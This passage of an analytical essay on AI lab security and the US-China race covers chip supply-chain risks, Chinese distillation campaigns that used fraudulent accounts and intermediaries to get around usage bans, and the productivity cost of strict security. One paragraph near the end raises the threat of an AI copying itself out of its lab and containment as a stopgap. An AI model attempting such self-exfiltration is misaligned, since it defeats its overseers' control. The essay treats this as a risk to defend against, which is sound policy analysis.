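They also identify a danger that vetting would not remove. AI data centres depend on foreign components, and Taiwan makes and packages most of the chips. If China had tampered with some of the parts, a national project that used them could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage from the start. Making everything in the United States would take years, and they fear the country may not have that long.

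This is a serious difficulty for Aschenbrenner, because a government project can vet its staff in months but can't replace its supply chain that quickly. The project could start with suspect parts or lose time waiting for clean ones. As a compromise, Thiergart proposes accepting that there is no time to move production home and adding other safeguards to limit the damage a bad component can do. An isolated network would help against a chip that secretly collects data, since the data still has to leave the building, but it would do much less against a chip designed to fail on command.

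### The dispute over distillation

Guards and isolated networks don't stop distillation, because the lab doing the copying poses as an ordinary customer. Anthropic describes Chinese labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, and calls this "systematic industrial espionage".

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used intermediaries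 known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users. When one route was blocked, their software switched to another.

When requests are spread in this way, each American company sees only part of a campaign, so Anthropic wants the labs to share what they detect with one another and with the government. It also wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is currently unclear.

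China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and useful, but the ministry's defence doesn't cover fake accounts or getting around a supplier's ban.

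People disagree more about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Anthropic says it plays a large role, alongside Chinese talent and access to restricted chips. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures measure how much of China's progress came from distillation.

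Ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. But even a small set of excellent worked solutions can greatly improve a model late in training, when developers teach it to reason. It is therefore plausible that distillation saved Chinese labs a lot of time and money. The claim that they would have made little progress without it is implausible, because they also had to design and train the models that learned from those answers.

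Distillation also can't copy a model that nobody outside the lab can use. If labs keep their best models for their own research, Chinese companies will learn less by posing as customers, and Chinese spies will have more reason to break in.

### What strict security costs

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research, but argues that the US is better off working at 90% speed and keeping its advantage than working at full speed and losing all of it to Chinese theft. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how fast China could progress without stealing.

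Suppose the US is seven months ahead and leaks let China match its pace, so the lead stays at seven months. Strict security then stops the leaks, but slows American labs. A year later, the lead, measured in months of progress at today's American pace, would be:

| | China alone works at 50% of today's American pace | China alone works at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Security slows American labs by 10%** | 11.8 months | 7 months |
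| **Security slows American labs by 30%** | 9.4 months | 4.6 months |

Security widens the lead only if the secured American labs still work faster than Chinese labs do by themselves. The table leaves out the theft Aschenbrenner fears most, in which China steals a model that can do AI research and the whole lead disappears at once. A lab might reasonably accept a 30% slowdown to prevent that. The trade-off barely applies to distillation, since blocking suspicious customers hardly slows researchers.

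Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers waiting for permission to run experiments or use new tools, which lengthens every cycle of trial and error. Protecting methods would be more disruptive than protecting weights. At the top security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a ban on remote work, limits on travel and possibly on-site living quarters. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, though AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Thiergart thinks the compartmentalization usual in secret government programmes would reduce the industry's productivity too much.

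The labs also depend heavily on foreign researchers, and Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for them. A rule based on nationality would be quick to apply but very blunt. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models was such a rule. It required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Excluding talented people can also help the rival. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of communism. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

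Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check what the labs are doing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the models a lab uses only internally may be its most dangerous, and already get little or no outside scrutiny. Restricting access would also slow the many safety researchers who experiment on the most capable model they can get. A lab can solve part of this problem by letting outside evaluators question and test a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. But Amodei wants evaluators to examine training processes too, and they can't do that without learning some of the lab's methods.

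### Why opponents of racing want security too

People who think the race is a mistake can still want model weights secured. A thief can remove a model's safeguards, and if criminals publish the stolen weights, nobody can recall them. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues for protection on these grounds, without relying on the need to beat China. Thiergart and colleagues also want security to guard against an AI that tries to copy itself out of the lab, and many of the barriers that would stop a spy would also stop the AI. Thiergart doesn't think any barrier could hold a superintelligence indefinitely, but believes containment could give people time to find a better solution.

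Critics of racing have one reason to be cautious about better security, which is that it makes racing more worthwhile. Nobody can win a decisive advantage by racing if China can copy whatever American labs build. Better security would also take away China's cheapest way of keeping up, which might make sabotage more tempting. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI does most AI research, and wants better security partly for that reason.

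The two groups disagree more about keeping methods secret than about protecting weights. It is hard for a lab to publish its safety techniques, as Amodei wants, while hiding whatever makes its models more capable, because the same technique often improves both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research, and it also made language models far more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of a method that would have been well worth stealing.
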